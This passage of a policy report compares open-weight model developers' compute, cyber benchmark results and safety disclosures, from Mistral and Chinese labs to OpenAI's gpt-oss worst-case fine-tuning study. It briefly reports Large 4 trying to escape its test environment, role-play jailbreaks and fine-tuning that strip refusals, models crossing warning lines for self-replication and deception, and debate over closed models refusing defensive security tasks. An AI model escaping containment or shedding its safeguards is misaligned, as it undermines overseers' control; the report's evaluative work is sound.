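Google trained Gemma 3 27B on 14 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion. If Mistral's token counts were in that range, the Small, Magistral Small, Devstral Small and Ministral models are all well below the threshold.

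LabIndex's *Mistral Medium 3.5* describes the model as dense, meaning that all 128 billion parameters are active for every token. Medium 3.5 would therefore reach the threshold with less data than Google used for Gemma 3 27B. Large 3 would need three times as much data as Medium 3.5, even though it has five times as many parameters in total.

Hardware gives a second estimate for Large 3, the model introduced in Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*. NVIDIA's *mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* says Mistral trained it on 3,000 H200s, which have about the same peak speed as the H100s used to train Phi-4. At 40% of that speed, the chips would take about 96 days to perform 10^25 operations. Without the length of the training run, this estimate can't show whether Large 3 is above or below the threshold.

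Mistral's own classification is only slightly more helpful. *Mistral Large 3.0*, a page on Mistral AI's AI Governance Hub, labels both the base and instruction-tuned versions "General Purpose AI Model", and ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card* reports the same classification for Medium 3.5. The label suggests that Mistral does not consider either model to pose systemic risk, since the AI Act has a separate name for models that do. But it is also the name of the wider category, which includes models with systemic risk.

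### Mistral's documentation

Mistral directs customers to the Governance Hub, where it offers technical documentation as a downloadable archive. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no preprint or peer-reviewed paper for Mistral Large 3 and no information on its pre-training data. Google and Meta, by contrast, put most of their capability results in long technical reports.

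EU law requires Mistral to publish summaries of its models' training data, but nothing about their capabilities. The AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* gives the summary for the smallest Ministral 3 model 57.93% for transparency, which is a C and close to Gemma 4's score. The lab found the summaries for the other Ministral 3 models largely identical. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives the company zero for disclosing how it crawls the web for training data.

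Mistral's changelog mentions no test of cyber, biological or autonomous capability for any release. The two entries tagged as security changes both concern leaks of users' data. This is weak evidence about Mistral's testing, because a changelog is written for programmers who need to know which models and features are available.

Large 4 is the only Mistral model graded here. The others are ungraded, like the later Phi models, because their release documents include the archives on the hub. Any of them could score 0 or higher.

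Mistral also publishes safety tools separate from its main models. One is Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter classifier for detecting unsafe content, which Mistral AI (2026) announced in August. Customers of its online service can also attach custom guardrails to an agent. Someone who downloads a model can leave them out.

### Coding agents

The Devstral models are coding agents that read a software project, edit files, run commands, look at the error messages and try again. A model works in much the same way in a capture-the-flag exercise, except that the goal is to break into a system instead of repairing a program. Some of Google's self-proliferation tasks for Gemma 2 were ordinary system administration. A developer that has already built the software to run a coding agent could therefore run such tests with little extra engineering.

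Mistral has since merged this ability into its general models. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) says the model combines the reasoning of Magistral, the image processing of Pixtral and the coding of Devstral. Anyone who downloads it as a chat assistant therefore also gets a coding agent. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026) lists 6.5 billion active parameters, so the model needs relatively little computation for each token.

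Mistral made a similar merger with Medium 3.5 in April 2026. The model runs Mistral's remote coding agents, which work in the cloud without constant supervision. LabIndex reports that it scored 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects. The benchmark measures ordinary programming skill, but such a score is also a good reason to test the model for hacking and autonomy.

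### Mistral Large 4

Mistral offered a preview of Large 4 through its online service on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The first announcements listed 49 billion active parameters, but the model card lists about 52 billion.

Press accounts of the launch, including The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*, report that Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. They give neither a token count nor the length of the run. Each of these chips can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% of peak speed one day's training comes to:

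3,800 × 86,400 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 ≈ 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP

At that rate, Mistral would have reached the EU threshold in about a month, or two months at half the efficiency. It would have taken about ten months to reach the American threshold of 10^26. Large 4 is therefore probably above the EU threshold and below the American one. The reinforcement learning, which was still running when the preview came out, also counts towards the total. News.at reports that Mistral's documents do not show how the company classifies the model under the AI Act.

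Mistral and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis both published cyber results for the preview. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Tom's Hardware) gives Artificial Analysis's scores, and Gerke's *Large 4* covers the timed competition.

| Test | Tester | Large 4 preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 challenges from security competitions | Mistral | 93% | Near zero for two leading closed models, which refused |
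| Capture-the-flag tasks in 40 minutes | Mistral | 18 of 19 | 16 of 19 for Z.ai's GLM 5.2 |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Artificial Analysis | 82% | 79% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
| CWE-Bench-AA | Artificial Analysis | 51% | 63% for MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
| DeepsecBench-AA | Artificial Analysis | 16% | 26% for MiMo-V2.6-Pro |

In CyberGym-E2E-AA, a model has to reproduce a real vulnerability in open-source software and then patch it. Large 4 had the highest score of any model on that test but was well behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro, another open-weight model, on the other two. Its Cybench score matches the 93.0% that Meta reported for Claude Opus 4.6 in April, although the number of attempts may have differed.

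Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the closed models in the Cybench comparison, scored near zero because they refused tasks, so their scores can't be used to rank their hacking ability. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, Mistral argues that such refusals obstruct defenders, who often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it. Yet Mistral also advertises that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, which it calls the highest rate it has measured among open models.

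The two claims are compatible if the model can tell defensive work from an attack, which Mistral says its safeguards are meant to do. But an attacker can describe a real target as a training exercise. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals, so the Cybench score is more likely to remain accurate than the other figure.

Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami* reports that Mistral had security companies, vetted partners and state institutions test a version with limited moderation and extended cyber capabilities between the preview and the release of the weights. This is close to the test with weakened safeguards that grade 3 requires for open weights. The 23-day delay was also a form of staged release, which Casper and colleagues found in none of the ten popular model families they surveyed.

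Large 4 receives a 2 for its published cyber scores. A 3 would also require published findings from the less restricted version, with the method and a baseline.

There is less evidence on autonomy. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* reports that, according to Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, the model tried to go beyond its testing environment, and the company had expected this and was able to prevent it. The article does not report what the model attempted or how often. Mistral also reports that Large 4 completed 59.9% of the tasks in AutomationBench, a test of multi-step work, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor. An increase of that size would normally justify a dedicated autonomy test.

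The preview's cyber scores may already understate what the downloadable model can do. Le Café du Geek's *Mistral Large 4 dévoile ses poids* (2026) reports that Mistral released an improved version in late October, which scored 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, up from 28%. The preview's results are useful to someone deciding whether to download the final model, but they are probably closer to a minimum than an upper limit on its capabilities.

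Mistral acknowledges that Large 4 could make real attacks easier. It offers a variant optimised for cybersecurity only to selected partners under contract. ChannelNews' *Orange Cyberdefense s’allie à Mistral AI pour renforcer ses services de cybersécurité* describes access controls, activity records and human supervision for one of those partners. These controls do not apply to the public weights.

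### Outside tests of refusals

Most other outside tests of Mistral models examine whether they refuse harmful requests. MLCommons' *Mistralai Mistral Large 2402* rated a 2024 model "Very Good" overall on a benchmark whose hazards include indiscriminate weapons. Enkrypt AI (2025), a company that sells AI security services, tested Mistral's Pixtral image models with prompts designed to defeat safeguards, and 68% of the prompts produced unsafe content. It also found the models 18 to 40 times more likely to produce dangerous CBRN output than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

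The figures are for different models and kinds of prompt, so they don't contradict each other. Enkrypt AI's multiple depends heavily on how rarely the comparison models failed. If a closed model gives a prohibited answer once in 200 attempts, a model that does so 20 times as often still refuses nine times in ten. Neither test shows whether the answers would have helped anyone make a weapon.

*Hannibal Mistral*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers newer models, including Large 3, Small 4, Medium 3.5 and all three sizes of Ministral 3. It reports that they failed to refuse harmful requests once the tester asked them to play even a simple character, though their default behaviour had become somewhat stricter over the preceding six months.

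### Commitments and the case for lighter duties

In May 2024, Mistral and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to assess severe risks before deploying a frontier model, to define what level of risk is intolerable, and to publish a framework explaining their approach before the next summit, in February 2025. The commitments define frontier models as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

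That definition excludes Mistral's small models and perhaps Large 4. Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* reports that the Large 4 preview scored 38.4 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, against 52.7 for GPT-6 Astra. A company that stays behind the leaders could keep the Seoul promise without testing any of its models.

Mistral also signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories have to write a safety framework and evaluate each such model for four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They have to report the results to the EU's AI Office, but have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to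 assess or reduce the risk.

The chapter therefore requires nothing for Small 4 and the Ministral models. It does not cover Large 3 either, if Mistral is right to regard it as an ordinary general-purpose model. If Large 4 is above the threshold and Mistral has not rebutted the presumption of systemic risk, the AI Office should receive an assessment of the model's biological and autonomous capabilities as well as its hacking ability, though people who download the weights might never see that assessment.

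Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has long argued for lighter rules. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act in 2023, he said the Act should regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying models alone. In July 2025 he joined other European executives in asking the EU to delay the Act's main obligations by two years. According to Cybernews, he has also dismissed American executives' warnings about existential risk as self-serving.

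In the foreword to a Mistral AI policy paper, Mensch warns more broadly that relying on foreign technology leaves Europe with less control over its future and more exposed to digital threats. Mistral adds that an organisation could lose access to a closed model during a cyberattack, when it needs the model most. Open weights remove that danger because nobody can switch them off remotely.

These are good reasons to release open models and to be careful with rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Fully assessing each of nearly 30 models in 22 months would be a heavy burden for a company of Mistral's size. The same reasons are weaker arguments against a short set of capability tests for each model family, particularly in cyber, where Mistral already runs the exercises and advertises the scores. A hospital or ministry that wants to defend itself with an open model also needs to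 know what an attacker could do with the same weights.

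## Chinese developers

Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and most of those with a compute estimate are below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Their developers have published few dangerous-capability results. The clearest exception is GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced it in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability.

These models also show that compute and capability are now only loosely connected. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the compute developers used and combines benchmark scores into a capability index.

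| Model | Release | Estimated compute | Share of the EU's 10^25 line | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 210% | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 330% | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 40% | 142.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 660% | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 58% | 148.2 |

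A DeepSeek model matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the compute. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the compute. However, Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative, and the margins of error on the two models' scores overlap. Both Chinese models score far higher than GPT-4, even though GPT-4 is above the compute threshold and they are below it.

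Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap has briefly closed on some tasks. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day of its July release, Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's most advanced model on a leaderboard for web-interface programming, a first for a Chinese model.

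### Which side of the threshold

DeepSeek's V4 family shows how close a model can come to the threshold. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 97% of the EU threshold, but V4-Pro is probably above it because the estimate leaves out some of the training compute. The estimate covers only the main training run, after which DeepSeek trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, and used them to teach a single final model. The formula also omits the computation that relates the tokens in a text to one another, which grows with the length of the text, and DeepSeek trained V4 on sequences of up to a million tokens. Together, these omissions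 would have to add only 3 × 10^23 FLOP to take V4-Pro past the threshold. Rounding in the published figures could not make up the difference by itself, because 49.5 billion parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens would still give only 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP.

The table below covers the main Chinese model families. The words in brackets are Epoch AI's confidence labels, and the two V4 figures come from the standard formula.

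| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | Estimated compute | Side of the EU line | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 37B | 45 trillion | 4.0 × 10^24 (confident) | Below | 0 to 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37B | 45 trillion | 4.2 × 10^24 (likely) | Below | Ungraded |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13B | 128 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24, from 32 trillion tokens | Below | 0, provisional |
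| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49B | 34 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24, from 33 trillion tokens | Probably above | 0, provisional |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8B or 16B | 104 trillion or more | No estimate | Probably below | Ungraded |
| Qwen3-235B | 22B | 76 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 (likely) | Below | 0 to 2 |
| Qwen3-Max (closed) | Unknown | Unknown | 1.5 × 10^25 (speculative) | Probably above | Ungraded |
| Qwen 3.5, 397B | 17B | 98 trillion | No estimate | Probably below | Ungraded |
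| Kimi K2 Thinking | 32B | 52 trillion | 4.2 × 10^24 (likely) | Below | Ungraded |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32B | 52 trillion | 5.8 × 10^24 (likely) | Below | Ungraded |
| Kimi K3 | Part of 2.8 trillion | Unknown | No estimate | Probably above | Ungraded |
| GLM-4.6 and 4.7 | 32B | 52 trillion | 4.4 × 10^24 (likely) | Below | Ungraded |
| GLM-5 | Part of 744B | Unknown | No estimate | Probably below | Ungraded |
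| GLM-5.3 | Accounts differ | Unknown | No estimate | Uncertain | 2 |

R1 and Qwen3 have a range of grades because the survey by Casper and colleagues rules out only a 3 for them.

The entries for Kimi K3 and GLM-5 are estimates based on models with similar designs. A model trained on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek's V4-Pro was, would reach the threshold with about 50 billion active parameters. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters in total, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, so it would need to activate 6.8% of them to reach the threshold. DeepSeek's models in the table activate between 3% and 6%, so GLM-5 is more likely to be below the threshold. Kimi K3 would need to activate only 1.8% of its parameters, a smaller share than DeepSeek's or Qwen's models activate, so it is more likely to be above. Either guess could be wrong if the developer used much more or much less data.

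It is harder to tell whether GLM-5.3 falls below the compute thresholds because accounts of its size conflict. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news item on deeplearning.ai, gives it 320 billion parameters and an MIT licence. However, noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that a Flash version has the plain MIT licence and that the main model's licence has an extra condition, so the 320 billion figure may describe Flash.

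Models as strong as V4-Pro may soon fall below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek reports that its newer base model performs on par with V4-Pro's, although DeepSeek lists only 8 or 16 billion active parameters for it. Even at the higher figure, DeepSeek would have needed about three times as much data as it used for V4-Pro to reach the threshold. The company ran the performance comparison itself, but under what it calls "strictly controlled" settings for all the models.

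### DeepSeek-R1 and V4

DeepSeek published R1's model card on 20 January 2025. A peer-reviewed paper on the model appeared in *Nature* on 17 September, after people had been downloading R1 for almost eight months and DeepSeek had replaced the original with the May version.

The earlier documents contain little about the risks specific to open weights. Casper and colleagues found none of their five safeguards mentioned in those documents.

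The journal version discusses misuse more directly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) cites it for the concern that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model remains vulnerable to jailbreaks, and that further training can weaken the model's protections. The framework also cites the paper's peer review as an example of good documentation. The developer's admissions are useful, but they describe how someone might misuse R1 and do not measure its biological or cyber capabilities. On their own, they would earn a score of 1.

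Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier, which a closed model would not have allowed to the same extent. However, that research can begin only once the weights are public, when DeepSeek can no longer recall them.

DeepSeek's V4 report has no safety section. After the standard benchmarks, its evaluation headings cover Chinese writing, search, white-collar tasks and coding agents. V4 therefore gets a provisional 0, which would change to a 2 if the standard benchmarks include even one hacking or biology score.

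DeepSeek had the means to test V4 for dangerous capabilities. It ran 24 benchmarks on the base models alone, and for training it built sandboxes, closed-off computing environments in which an agent can run commands. A capture-the-flag exercise needs much the same equipment. DeepSeek judged that V4-Pro trailed the leading closed models by three to six months in reasoning, and by June 2026 those models were strong enough for their developers to test them extensively for misuse. DeepSeek may have run such tests privately, but the structure of the V4 report shows no sign of them.

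### GLM-5.3

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, deliberately trained its flagship model, GLM-5.3, to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August, it said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. During that time, only selected security partners had access to the sensitive abilities.

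Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench. According to noze, Z.ai said it ran the evaluations in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding-agent software, with maximum reasoning effort and no web access. Using another company's tool makes the results easier to reproduce, but they may understate what GLM-5.3 could do with software designed for attacks or with web access.

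eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that a public ledger documents 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. The ledger is more concrete evidence than a benchmark score because it concerns software that people use. However, the total doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many of them the model could have exploited without help.

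GLM-5.3 receives a 2. Z.ai reportedly arranged for partners to evaluate the model, but accounts of the release don't include the findings. A 3 would also require a published result from testing the model with its safeguards weakened.

According to eWeek, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, said he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delayed release of weights on safety grounds. The two-week delay gave defenders some time to repair flaws, but the access controls ended when the weights were released. In October, Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

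Z.ai has since helped write a standard that its own release may not have met. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones in a framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai developed together and published in November 2026. A green model can have its weights released in full, a yellow one needs a restricted or staged release, and a red one should be held back. A model counts as green only if the risk remains acceptable even for versions that someone has maliciously modified.

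Tse and colleagues therefore call for developers to simulate tampering before release. Ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's dangerous capabilities, because a determined user might get more out of it. Testing the model after further training or direct changes to its weights gives a better estimate of the upper bound. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3's staged release as an example to follow, but they report no results from a tampered version, so nobody outside Z.ai can tell whether the model was green when its weights were released.

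### How many developers disclose such tests

No published count covers all Chinese releases, but several partial counts have similar results. In Casper and colleagues' table of ten popular model families, the documentation for all five American families mentions filtering the training data for safety. Among the three Chinese families, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, only the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen3 does. These figures cover precautions rather than dangerous-capability tests, and they predate GLM-5.3.

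The Future of Life Institute names five companies that had published or updated fuller safety frameworks by the summer of 2026. None of the five is Chinese, although the institute's index covers the same three Chinese companies. The French company Mistral also received an F for risk assessment, as those three did, so nationality does not fully explain the pattern. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight models in several jurisdictions, also finds that safety practices differ widely between developers as well as between countries, and that no standard is widely adopted.

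Concordia AI has tried to fill the gap by running its own tests. Its monitoring platform covers 15 leading developers worldwide in four domains: cyber attacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which introduced the platform in 2025, says that developers' own assessments are unstandardised and rarely verified independently, and that one-off outside evaluations cannot show change over time.

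Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse had improved by the first quarter of 2026, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had passed a key threshold. These results help people who use the models, but they do not raise any release's grade because the developers did not publish them.

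Concordia AI wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai, one of the companies it monitors, so it is not a disinterested observer of that company. Wagner, who said GLM-5.3's delay was new, works at Concordia AI. Even so, Concordia AI's repeated tests of many companies are more useful for tracking changes than a single developer's claims.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

Chinese institutions have also produced detailed methods for testing dangerous capabilities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, developed a general risk framework with Concordia AI in 2025 and issued a second version in July 2026. It uses red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warnings that call for stronger precautions. The analysis behind them considers three things:

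- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what controls people use the model
- the threat source, such as a malicious user or a fault in the model
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do that would make the harm possible

Tse and colleagues also consider society's resilience, such as how well companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. They argue that the capability threshold should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its users or withdraw it. They also want evaluators to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do with further training.

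In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai AI Laboratory applied its method to many models from different companies in seven areas: cyber offence, biology and chemistry, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or deception.

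Those findings predate GLM-5.3 by more than a year, and its developer delayed that model because of its cyber ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), the laboratory's update, introduced more complex hacking scenarios and examined how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. It covers five areas but omits biology and chemistry, so the 2025 results remain the laboratory's main evidence on weapons.

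This work weakens the claim that Chinese researchers do not recognise the risks Western companies test for, because the laboratory's categories include all three domains used to grade releases in this report. Chinese developers could have adopted the laboratory's tests or published its scores for their models with their release documents.

### Rules and commitments in China

Chinese authorities regulate AI closely, but mainly to control the content it generates. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes regulators as focused on information security and on keeping generated content within state rules, with much less attention to catastrophic misuse. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* cites research showing that political requirements have become part of the technical standards for generative AI. A company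 can meet those standards without learning anything about its model's hacking ability.

The recent amendment to the Cybersecurity Law says the state will improve risk monitoring and safety oversight of AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* concludes that it creates no new binding duties for developers and does not directly address the misuse of AI for cyber attacks.

Guidance has gone further than law. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. Its advice on open models, according to Tse and colleagues, is that developers and open-source communities should agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. A developer could follow this advice without publishing a capability score. Official priorities may be shifting, since Concordia AI reported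 in September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, runs the closest thing China has to an official testing programme. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, released in February 2026, added tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains to older ones that dealt largely with content. Companies are invited to register for the assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a developer that expects a poor result can choose not to take part.

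The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It launched in February 2025, and little about it was public at the time, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

International commitments add little for most of these companies. Z.ai was the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to subdepthtech's blog post *I monitored Chinese AI model for bias*. Like Mistral, it therefore had until February 2025 to publish a framework. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI appeared 21 months late and offers recommendations to developers in general instead of binding Z.ai to specific limits.

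Its scope nevertheless suits efficient models better than a compute threshold does. Tse and colleagues apply it to open-weight models whose capabilities in risky areas approach or match the frontier, regardless of training compute. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could therefore qualify even if it used a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. They also recommend new tests after a material change in training data, methods, tools or form of release, so a developer could not rely indefinitely on results for an older version. They ask only for simplified evaluation of models well below the frontier, and a developer four months behind the frontier might argue that its models fall into this group.

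### Why developers publish so little

The emphasis on content is the most convincing explanation. People the Asia Society spoke to in Shanghai said that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter, not a research priority of their own. A company with that approach will test for forbidden topics if that is what regulators ask about. Beijing has also given developers little reason to expect trouble over open releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider their distribution an unacceptable risk.

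Limited computing power is a weaker explanation. Several people told the Asia Society that American chip export restrictions leave laboratories with less computing power for testing. This could limit long agent evaluations with many attempts, or the retraining of a very large model to remove its refusals. It does not explain why there is no short benchmark run from a company that had just trained a model on 33 trillion tokens.

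Release speed probably plays some part. Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.1 in April, GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August, or about one model every two months. Studies with human participants would be hard to complete on that schedule, but automated tests are fast enough, and Z.ai made time for two weeks of outside evaluation.

Some Chinese experts also doubt that the risks emphasised in the West deserve the same priority. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report in which a state-affiliated think tank accepts loss of control as a risk but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near term. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, for lack of substantial evidence. A developer that shares these views has a principled reason to give autonomy tests the lowest priority.

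The same reasoning does not extend to hacking. The think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyber attacks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes one analyst who found "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in China and the United States, but it warns that the Communist Party's political goals constrain what individual companies and scientists can do. For cyber risk at least, disagreement about risk categories cannot explain why DeepSeek has not published results, and Z.ai, another Chinese company, has published its scores.

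## Two smaller models assessed in depth: OpenAI's gpt-oss and Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite

OpenAI and Amazon have each published a detailed dangerous-capability assessment of a model smaller than their flagships. OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, an open-weight family from August 2025, because it could not recall the weights once people had downloaded them. Amazon assessed Nova 2.0 Lite, a closed model, under a company policy and published the results in January 2026. Neither company gave training compute as a reason for its assessment.

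### gpt-oss and its training compute

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two mixture-of-experts models. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, and the smaller has 20.9 billion, of which 3.6 billion are active. OpenAI says only that it trained them on "trillions of tokens", which is too vague for the standard formula. But it does disclose that the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours, or hours of work by a single H100 chip. At 40% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the same assumption as for Phi-4, that gives:

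(2.1 × 10^6) × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

| Assumption | Estimated compute | Share of the EU's 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 30% |
| 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed | 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 60% |
| 16-bit arithmetic at full speed throughout | 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 76% |

To reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in that time, the chips would have had to use 8-bit arithmetic and sustain about 66% of their peak speed, which is unlikely. OpenAI gives the chip time in its description of pre-training, so the figure may leave out the later reinforcement learning. On the first estimate, reinforcement learning would have had to use more than twice as much compute as pre-training to take the model past the threshold.

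The first estimate also implies about 98 trillion training tokens, more than twice as many as Meta used for Llama 4 Scout. If the chips averaged 24% of peak speed, as Phi-4's apparently did, the figures fall to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP and 59 trillion tokens. The smaller gpt-oss model needed just over a tenth as many chip-hours, so its compute is probably around 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Both models are therefore very likely below the EU threshold.

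### The worst-case question

OpenAI tests its models under its Preparedness Framework, a company policy that tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI first ran its usual tests on the larger gpt-oss model and found it below High in all three categories.

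That could have ended the assessment of a closed model, but OpenAI argued that testers of an open-weight model also have to consider how a malicious user could modify it. OpenAI therefore asked whether someone could train gpt-oss to reach High in biology or cyber, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the study OpenAI ran to answer these questions. The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They used OpenAI's best training methods and kept the resulting models private. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build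 a comparable model from scratch.

Wallace and colleagues say developers of earlier open models had estimated harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. This slightly understates the testing of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which were released with capability scores, though not for versions that didn't refuse such requests.

### Biology results

The table covers four of OpenAI's biology tests. "All models" means the gpt-oss versions, OpenAI's closed model o3, and the three open models in the comparison: DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

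| Test | Expert baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused; the version trained for biology beat the experts |
| Tacit knowledge, rarely written down | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | All models between the two |
| ProtocolQA, finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | All models below |
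| TroubleshootingBench, finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | All models below |

The first row shows how much a refusal can hide.

Overall, the version trained for biology did slightly worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. On tacit knowledge, Wallace and colleagues found the biology version one point ahead of o3, but o3 is ahead in the model card. They tested a near-final version and the card covers the released one, so small differences are expected.

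The answer to the second question is less clear. On most tests, at least one of the other open models scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. TroubleshootingBench was an exception: gpt-oss did significantly better than all three even before the extra training. This test may be the most informative, because its procedures came from scientists' own laboratory work and were not available online for a model to memorise. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier.

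OpenAI did not give the other open models the same extra training. They might also have improved with it, so the comparison may overstate how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to them. As a result, nobody learned how dangerous those models could become. R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 were already public, and their developers had not done a comparable study.

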